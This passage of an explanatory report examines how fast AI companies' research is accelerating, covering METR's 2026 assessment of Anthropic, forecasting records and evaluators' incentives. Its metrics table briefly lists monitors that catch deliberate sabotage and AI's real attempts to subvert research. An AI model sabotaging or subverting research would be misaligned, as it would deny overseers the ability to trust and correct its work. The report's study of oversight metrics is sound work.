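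They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that a 1 percent increase in research effort makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient. Judging from past models, each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent.

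The actual increase per point is much harder to measure. Anthropic's engineers reported in early 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Between February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, each point would lead to a little over half of another, so the acceleration would fade without more people or chips.

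The 9 percent figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and if the gain were only twofold, each point would add about 4 percent. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which the tools improved greatly, so the first few points may have added almost nothing and the latest ones much more than 9 percent.

Even below the threshold, progress may not be steady, because developers are still adding staff and chips. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming. By contrast, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how a speedup could fade. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low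 branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then slows again.

### Discoveries and test scores

Another approach is to count results instead of inputs. In its August note, METR looked through public records of discoveries for changes of pace around January 2026.

The clearest change was in computer security. People reported 9 vulnerabilities in the widely used program cURL in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Serious harm seems to have grown less. In the first half of 2026, one company counted 45 percent more known vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers had exploited. Attackers often exploit a vulnerability months after its discovery, so the count of exploited vulnerabilities may still rise.

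Mathematics has probably sped up too, though METR finds this harder to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a large public archive of papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but that count includes trivial papers. AI helped solve three problems on well-known lists, which is too few to establish a rate.

METR found no clear change in the rate of improvement across seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, which are the closest of the three to AI research. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. This surprised METR because AI systems had set several new records on optimization problems at very little cost.

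AI companies may keep their best methods secret, which could explain part of the puzzle. Secrecy cannot explain Stockfish, because its code is public. The reason in that case may be that few people have spent much money on using AI to improve it, whereas companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws. METR had agents collect and analyze the data, and it warns that mistakes probably remain.

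Test scores measure the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

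The speed-up began with the first reasoning models in 2024, before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. A new training method can therefore accelerate progress without AI doing much of the research.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can underestimate progress when they see no results, because companies use their newest models before the public can. They see the right pace a few months late if the delay before release stays the same, but misjudge it if the delay changes. If a company finishes two models 12 months apart and releases the first after 2 months and the second after 6, the public sees a 16-month gap and thinks progress is 25% slower than it is. If the delay instead shrinks from 6 months to 2, the gap is only 8 months and progress looks 50% faster than it is.

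A company's inputs can sometimes hint at what it is holding back. An OpenAI chart shows that the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from about $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that employees had gained access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, outsiders who dated the improvement from the model's September release were more than a month late. But managers could also have urged researchers to use more agents, and the chart alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

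Some released models also do less than they could. METR notes that Anthropic added measures to its Fable 5 model that limit its help with developing advanced AI systems. A researcher who finds the public version weak at that work may be measuring the restriction rather than the model's ability.

### Measures of progress and measures of effort

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and independent researchers could track. Only one of them measures progress directly.

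| What the metrics cover | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Progress | Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score |
| AI's research ability on tests | AI's scores on research tasks; its scores compared with those of people and of people using AI |
| Staff opinion | Researchers' reports of how they use AI and how much it speeds them up |
| Working methods | AI's role in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; what AI may do without approval |
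| Inputs | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending |
| Safety and oversight | Whether monitors catch deliberate sabotage; tests for misbehavior; defects in AI's work; AI's real attempts to subvert research |

An input can grow for reasons unrelated to automation. Computing's share of research spending rises when AI replaces researchers, but also when chips get more expensive or a company wastes them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. For instance, if internal agents use a growing share of computing power while customers use a shrinking share, the company's general growth is less likely to explain the change.

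The metric for progress can also improve when the best achievable score does not. Reaching a score of 50 percent could take less compute every year while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75 percent. Nor does the metric show how much of a gain AI caused.

Measures of automation may give little warning of a sudden jump in research speed. If AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than people, the bottleneck formula says research runs about 9 times faster when that share is 90 percent and about 50 times faster when it is 99 percent. A company could also automate nearly everything except choosing what to study and see little acceleration, if that choice takes up most of the time.

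Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders start by estimating the number of researchers and how computing power is divided, because public sources make both estimates feasible. These are inputs to research, whereas efficiency gains track progress directly. To calculate those gains, outsiders need to know how much computing power was used to train each model, but in 2024 many leading developers stopped publishing that figure for the first and largest stage of training.

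## The interests of those who judge AI progress from outside

Outsiders have little data on how fast AI companies' research is moving, so the public mostly relies on a few groups to interpret that data. Each group stands to gain or lose from its conclusions. During the missile gap, the Air Force's high forecasts matched its interests, but nobody could prove that those interests had caused the forecasts. The same problem arises with AI, although researchers have now scored enough forecasts to roughly test whether interests influence them.

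The table lists each group's likeliest incentives, inferred from how it earns its money or reputation.

| Group | If it concludes that progress is fast | If it concludes that progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Their work looks more necessary, but companies may resent the publicity | Companies stay friendly, but donors see less need for warnings |
| Safety organizations | More money, recruits and attention, but embarrassment if nothing happens | More credibility with doubters, but less urgency |
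| Scenario forecasters | More readers, but a date that can pass uneventfully | Less to retract, but fewer readers |
| Academic skeptics | They may have to give up published views | Events seem to bear them out |
| Investors | Their AI holdings gain value | Those betting against AI profit |
| Journalists | A dramatic story | A story about hype |
| Governments | Grounds for spending or regulation, but conflict with industry | No conflict now, but blame after a surprise |
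| AI companies | Capital, customers and support for restraint, but more scrutiny | Less regulation, but a weaker case to investors |

Safety campaigners and shareholders may agree on little else, but both can have an interest in reporting fast AI progress, because it alarms the campaigners and pleases the shareholders.

### Evaluators and their access

METR relies on donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Its stated mission includes "evidence-backed early warnings", so a long run of reassuring results could make fundraising harder. Despite this incentive, its staff did not expect much acceleration at Anthropic before they investigated.

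METR also needs the companies' permission to see anything secret. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models for a joint report, but METR notes that the companies had approval over which nonpublic evidence it published. In November 2026 Anthropic could still redact whatever it liked, though METR was free to say that Anthropic had done so.

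A company may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it, so evaluators have a reason to be gentle, and outsiders would struggle to notice if they were. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) restricts knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames to discuss them. This protects the companies' secrets but leaves few colleagues able to check a judgment.

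Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from AI companies. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, by METR's founder, presents METR's refusal of payment for evaluations as part of its independence. Apollo Research, another evaluator, calls for fair compensation in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Payment would make evaluators less dependent on donors who want warnings but more dependent on clients who may want reassurance.

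Epoch AI, which publishes the capability index that many of these arguments rely on, has interests on several sides. Its *Support us* page lists about $47.8 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving since June 2022, roughly 95 percent of the donations for which it gives an amount. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two investment firms. It owns AI and semiconductor stocks, which give it a reason to hope that AI does well. The investment firms have more reason to want accuracy, because they can lose money on a forecast that is too high or too low.

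### Safety organizations and scenario writers

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than people, by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project (2025) counted about a million visitors to the scenario's website. By September it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. Jaan Tallinn pays for that fund, and his priorities include efforts to restrict AI, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The AI Futures Project now proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Early dates therefore help its fundraising and its policy proposal, but the year in the scenario's title will also make a wrong forecast hard to hide.

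80,000 Hours, which encourages people to take up careers reducing the risks of AI, also benefits from urgency. Yet in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, its podcast host, Wiblin (2026), recalls explaining why experts had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human intellectual work, later than before. He calls the explanation perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published, because opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates. His mistake made AGI look further away, which went against his organization's apparent interest.

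Wiblin also warned his audience against reading too much into METR's time horizons. METR's rule of thumb is that, at the task length where a model succeeds half the time, it always completes a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company could not hand all work of that length to the model.

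Alarming AI timelines can also lose campaigners support. A participant in the forum discussion *Enough about AI timelines* argued that such timelines create panic and encourage people to quibble over the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

### Investors, journalists and governments

Some investors publish forecasts about the industry they invest in. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027, and he went on to run a fund that invests in AI. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The venture capitalist Nathan Benaich produces the annual State of AI Report, which grades its own forecasts. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. Neither count shows whether the misses were too optimistic or too pessimistic,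 so neither can reveal an investor's bias.

Journalists can attract readers by reporting a breakthrough or a backlash. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a new AI test result excites journalists every few months and that nuance gets lost. Good Judgment had a commercial reason to object, because it sells human forecasts and was disputing claims about when AI would forecast better than people. But its specific complaint was that a summary gave a different impression from the full report, and anyone can check that by reading both.

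Governments may want evidence of fast progress abroad to justify spending at home. In 1982 Japan launched the Fifth Generation project, a $400 million attempt to lead the world in computing for AI. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the Defense Department began a program whose goals included tanks that could navigate on their own. The Japanese project missed many of its goals. The New York Times reported in 1992 that some American computer scientists privately thought colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat to win government money. Critics had made a similar accusation against the Air Force during the missile gap.

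### The companies' mixed motives

AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate their progress and to play it down. Wiblin estimates that the industry is spending about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and will need roughly that much revenue every year to earn a good return. Claims that AI will soon do far more work make this spending look sensible. The same claims can also support calls for restraint. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for international work on ways to manage the speed of development.

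People who disagree about AI have scrutinized the same claims. After METR's assessment, Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Naam, who doubts that superintelligence is near, called it irresponsible for Anthropic to predict such rapid progress while withholding the best evidence. Neither wanted to rely on the company's word, though they expected the withheld evidence to show different things.

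Companies' motives are so mixed that it is hard to predict what they will report. In a survey at the start of 2025, many forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skill because high scores would attract scrutiny. The median forecast for the year's best score was 62 percent, but the best score companies reported was 82 percent.

### Scored forecasts

The survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a useful test of whether fear inflates forecasts. Most of its 421 participants heard about it through a newsletter or social media. Three-quarters of all participants saw more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction.

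| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

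This worried group overestimated only two of the seven results. One was public concern about technology, possibly because they expected others to share their worry. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Experts in another survey expected too little progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 about a difficult programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

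The test set had only 15 problems, so 14 percent means about two correct answers and 33 percent means five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for three different problems in total. GPT-5.2's score is therefore only a rough measure of how much models had improved. The experts were still clearly wrong, because they had been asked about the best score and thought this one was five years away.

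The institute's older tournament, from 2022, included 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four AI tests, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. If enthusiasm for their own fields raised the experts' forecasts, it made their AI forecasts more accurate and their hydrogen forecasts less accurate.

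Four misses on AI are also weaker evidence than they seem. The superforecasters gave the four results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on advances in the same kind of model, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake that affected every forecast. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3 percent.

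The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. For example, they had expected the best score on a software test to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5. However, OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. If progress continued at 65 percent of the pace, the events they had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

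The AI Futures Project's overestimate matches its interests, but the way it graded that overestimate does not. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given a more flattering 75 to 84 percent. It averaged by category instead, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and got 58 to 66 percent. It also moved its forecasts later during 2025, which made its warning less urgent. It introduced its next revision, in April 2026, with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

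The grade also depends heavily on the measure used. Naam compared the original scenario with the tasks that AI completes reliably inside companies and found that the scenario overstated the length of those tasks more than 100-fold. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI's speed-up of research as behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, as one of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts. Their scenario had AI making research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is close to that, at about a twofold acceleration from all causes.

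In these records, one group underestimated progress on a programming test, and another overestimated progress on a mixture of measures. The records do not show why, because nobody recorded each forecaster's funding or compared forecasters with different interests on the same questions. They are also weak evidence about who will be right about AGI, because people's accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

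### The argument that short timelines are self-serving

In 2019 some critics said that short timelines, or forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, were a scam, though they thought most people promoting them were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying. They argued that large sums go to people who promise results soon. For example, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won €1.3 billion in European funding but did not succeed. Fear of a rival can also raise money, as the Fifth Generation project showed.

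The critics also objected to secrecy. Some believers in short timelines said they could not publish their best reasons without helping others build dangerous AI. Outsiders could not test this claim. Doubters could also be shunned for speaking up. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology avoided being seen at lunch with him.

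Defenders replied that the critics had looked at only one side's incentives. In 2019 many AI researchers considered long timelines more respectable. Some had lost funding when earlier excitement about AI collapsed, and they did not want to encourage another round of it. Many people with short timelines worked for nonprofits and had no product to sell, although a nonprofit that studies a danger benefits when people fear it.

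The defenders had a fair point that a technical insight can be dangerous to share. But a forecaster can still publish the probabilities and say how much of the reasoning is private, so that readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

A similar case can be made against skeptics. A professor whose methods differ from the companies' looks wiser if the companies' models stop improving, and a well-known critic may find it hard to admit that the models are still improving. Skeptics can also protect themselves by deciding, after a model passes a test, that the test never measured intelligence. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts a crash and expresses hope that it will prompt soul-searching among effective altruists, members of a charitable movement in which worry about AI is common. A crash would partly vindicate its author.

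Both arguments explain why people might hold a belief without good evidence, but neither gives any evidence about AI. Whatever their motives, the optimists of 2019 were right that AI had far more room to improve than most people thought, though that does not make the dates they predicted right.

Readers should give less weight to a claim when its source has an interest in making it. Suppose a company would announce a research speed-up 90 percent of the time if it had one and 60 percent of the time if it did not. A reader who began with even odds should raise the probability of a speed-up to 60 percent after the announcement. If the company were equally likely to make the announcement either way, the probability should stay at 50 percent. It should fall below 50 percent only if the company were more likely to announce a speed-up when it had none. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about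 people who were surprised by METR's findings. He thinks they should have taken more seriously the company insiders who had been saying much the same for months.

### Early warnings and central estimates

As with missile estimates, a group that fears a late warning more than a false alarm may reasonably warn of a danger before it thinks the danger is likely. METR, for example, argues that events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious.

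Readers still need to know what such a group considers most likely, because readers face different decisions. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably do the most good if advanced AI is two to ten years away, while efforts to improve the future in other ways do more good if it is over ten years away. A donor choosing between them would be misled by a date that someone had moved earlier as a precaution.

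METR gave both a central estimate and a range for Anthropic's acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also published their own forecasts alongside their grades. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, two or more years later than in the scenario. People who know only the title will probably take 2027 as the forecast.

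## Outside forecasts checked against an inside assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest thing yet to an after-the-fact record of how fast an AI company's research was moving. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, and most people who had made an estimate beforehand had given a lower figure. But METR's estimate has a wide range, and readers cannot see most of the evidence for it.

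### METR's access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of these records, which included test scores for unreleased models, data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code and spending on AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring acceleration often met the team.

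Unlike the inspectors in Iraq, METR had no power to demand anything. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

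METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages to redact and kept the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic cut.

### Twice the earlier rate

Most of the METR staff on the project supported the central estimate of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The estimate compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks.

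The main evidence that METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A reader who reanalyzed the published chart put the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors), reports that almost every version gave about two. Both can be true if most of the results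 were near two and a few were far from it.

Outsiders could not have drawn the same chart, because it included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models made that account much harder to defend.

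METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits that estimate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. The 80 percent is therefore the least secure of METR's main figures, especially as it is a subjective judgment and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning.

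The Slack polls are even weaker evidence. Employees voted with emoji reactions and put their own speed-up at about 12 times, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

### How much AI added

METR's figures imply a rough estimate of AI's own contribution. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9 of the old rate, and AI accounts for 80 percent of it:

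1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation gives 1.24 if the total acceleration is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. Another way to measure AI's effect is to compare today's pace with the pace without AI, which would be 1.18 times the old rate. By this measure, AI multiplies the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6.

A 1.7-fold gain in overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because companies use more computing power to train them. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better methods would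 have to arrive three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Finding better methods also takes two inputs, labor and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, and the supply of computing power is on its old path, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor. Tripling it takes nine times the labor. The two steps together give

pace of progress = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(labor multiplier)

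AI that makes researchers twice as productive speeds up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. To speed up progress 1.7-fold, AI must make researchers about 6 times as productive, and to double it, 9 times. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times for a doubling, but raises her figure to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 in the staff polls. The match only mildly supports either number, since the polls were so casual and her result depends on the weights she assumes. For example, if labor had an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take about 6 times the labor instead of 9. But the formula explains how employees could feel many times faster while the company's models improved only twice as fast.

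### What people had expected

In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had used Anthropic's published code counts to estimate how much coding agents helped the company's researchers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had published forecasts in August. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compares those forecasts with METR's result. Mowshowitz reports what METR's team and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected.

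Anthropic had also given figures in its August risk report and in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and risks. Mowshowitz reports the figure from the Claude Opus 5.5 card, and Infobae reports the one from the Haiku 5.5 card.

| Who | When | Estimate | Nearest figure from METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment team | Before the assessment | No substantial acceleration | About 2x in all |
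| Kwa | July 2026 | Coding agents more than double a researcher's output | None |
| Greenblatt | For 2026 | 1.15x to 1.3x | About 2x in all, 1.7x from AI |
| AI Futures Project, fastest forecast | August 2026 | Under 4% chance of 1.7x or more in November | About 1.7x from AI |
| Anthropic, public risk report | August 2026 | Less than 2x | 1.97x |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | September 2026 | At least 1.5x | 1.9x on the index |
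| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | By early November 2026 | About 1.7x | 1.9x on the index |

Not all of these are clear misses. Anthropic's "at least 1.5x" is compatible with 1.9x. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24x, which is inside Greenblatt's range. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt nevertheless says he was seriously wrong.

### Why the estimates were low

Only the Haiku 5.5 figure has a documented explanation. METR says its own figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. With the same index and a few more months of data, the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9. The missing data would have affected every outsider who relied on public models.

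METR's team expected little acceleration. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, they write that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Without more computing power, speeding up would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input. The team reasoned from inputs but did not assume that output equals capacity, and their reasoning may well be correct. If METR is right about the cause, the other input was AI labor, and the team had underestimated how much of it Anthropic had.

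The team may have done so because of METR's earlier measurements. METR had tested AI agents on the contest to train a small language model. Each run could cost up to $10,000, and the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of only about 1 and 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Anthropic's researchers had newer models and far larger budgets. METR's staff had also reported smaller gains from AI in their own work than any other group in METR's survey. If they took their own experience as a guide to Anthropic's, that was mirror imaging, but they have not said they did.

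Kwa, also at METR, reached a higher estimate by working from an input, the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that each line was as good as before, Kwa found that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. Colleagues disagreed with him, and Anthropic itself had warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Even if his result were correct, it would not imply that progress had doubled. By the formula above, a labor multiplier of 2 gives an overall pace multiplier of about 1.2, well within what Greenblatt expected.

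Greenblatt could therefore have believed that AI made Anthropic's researchers twice as productive and still have forecast 1.15x to 1.3x. It is unclear whether he reasoned this way, so the cause of his error is uncertain.

The AI Futures Project had a published model to examine, but Lifland and colleagues could not determine what was wrong with it. They tried different parameters and changes to the model's structure, and they call their analysis highly preliminary. Their interest in early dates does not explain the error, because even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the fastest of theirs, expected less acceleration than METR found.

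Other outsiders had expected a slowdown or distrusted the company's figures. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that improvement in the length of tasks AI can do would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would by then take up a sizable share of computing power, leaving less room for rapid growth. This forecast infers output from a single input, and it may still come true. In another forum thread, *wunan's shortform*, a participant did not believe the gains that Anthropic's staff had reported for an earlier model, because programmers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. The trial was a good reason to discount the staff's answers, but a poor reason to expect no acceleration, since it tested the tools of early 2025.

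### The August risk report

Anthropic had the data, so its own public estimate was low for a different reason. Its responsible scaling policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, includes a threshold for acceleration. By Cotra's account, the company meets the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic has committed to having stronger security and monitoring in place by that point.

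In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

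"Less than 2" accurately describes 1.97, but a reader would not guess from it that the company was almost at its threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report, quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." "Less than 2" was a reassuring estimate by the definition used for Cold War estimates, and it suited an organization that would face new obligations at a factor of two. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might have welcomed a higher number. The wording alone does not show which interest, if either, mattered.

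METR had also doubted Anthropic's earlier reports. In May METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's staff could therefore find Anthropic's arguments too weak while expecting little acceleration themselves.

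### Problems with the yardstick

Anthropic's index combines tests that a computer can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such tests favor tidy tasks over messy real work. But his comparison of test scores with everyday tasks used little data from Anthropic, which had released less than OpenAI and Google, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's acceleration extends to messier work. METR also says it does not know.

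The index could also miss real progress. METR notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than what models can do in practice. For example, Rodriguez reports that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI systems have begun solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The best models also already score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests, which leaves little room to show improvement.

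The estimated acceleration depends as much on the comparison period as on the tests. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20 points a year instead of about 15, the same 29 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.45.

Data from other companies gives some support to this doubt. When METR included models from all developers, it got an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.9. Anthropic may have started behind and been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the doubling was one company's recovery, and progress at the leading edge of the industry sped up less. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he checked the comparison with public data, but he says the check convinced him of it. METR's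 internal evidence covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show how fast OpenAI or Google is moving.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects to the straight line that METR drew through the scores after October 2025. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he finds an acceleration of about 1.4. His objection is compatible with METR's finding on computing power, because a company whose computing power grows steadily may still use it in occasional large steps. The reader who reanalyzed the chart also allowed for a jump and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, but guessed which unreleased models belonged to the Mythos family.

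METR thinks its newest data makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. On the published evidence alone, an acceleration of 1.4 to 1.6 is about as defensible as one of 1.9. Readers who prefer the higher figure are mostly trusting METR's judgment of the evidence it saw.

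### The argument over redactions

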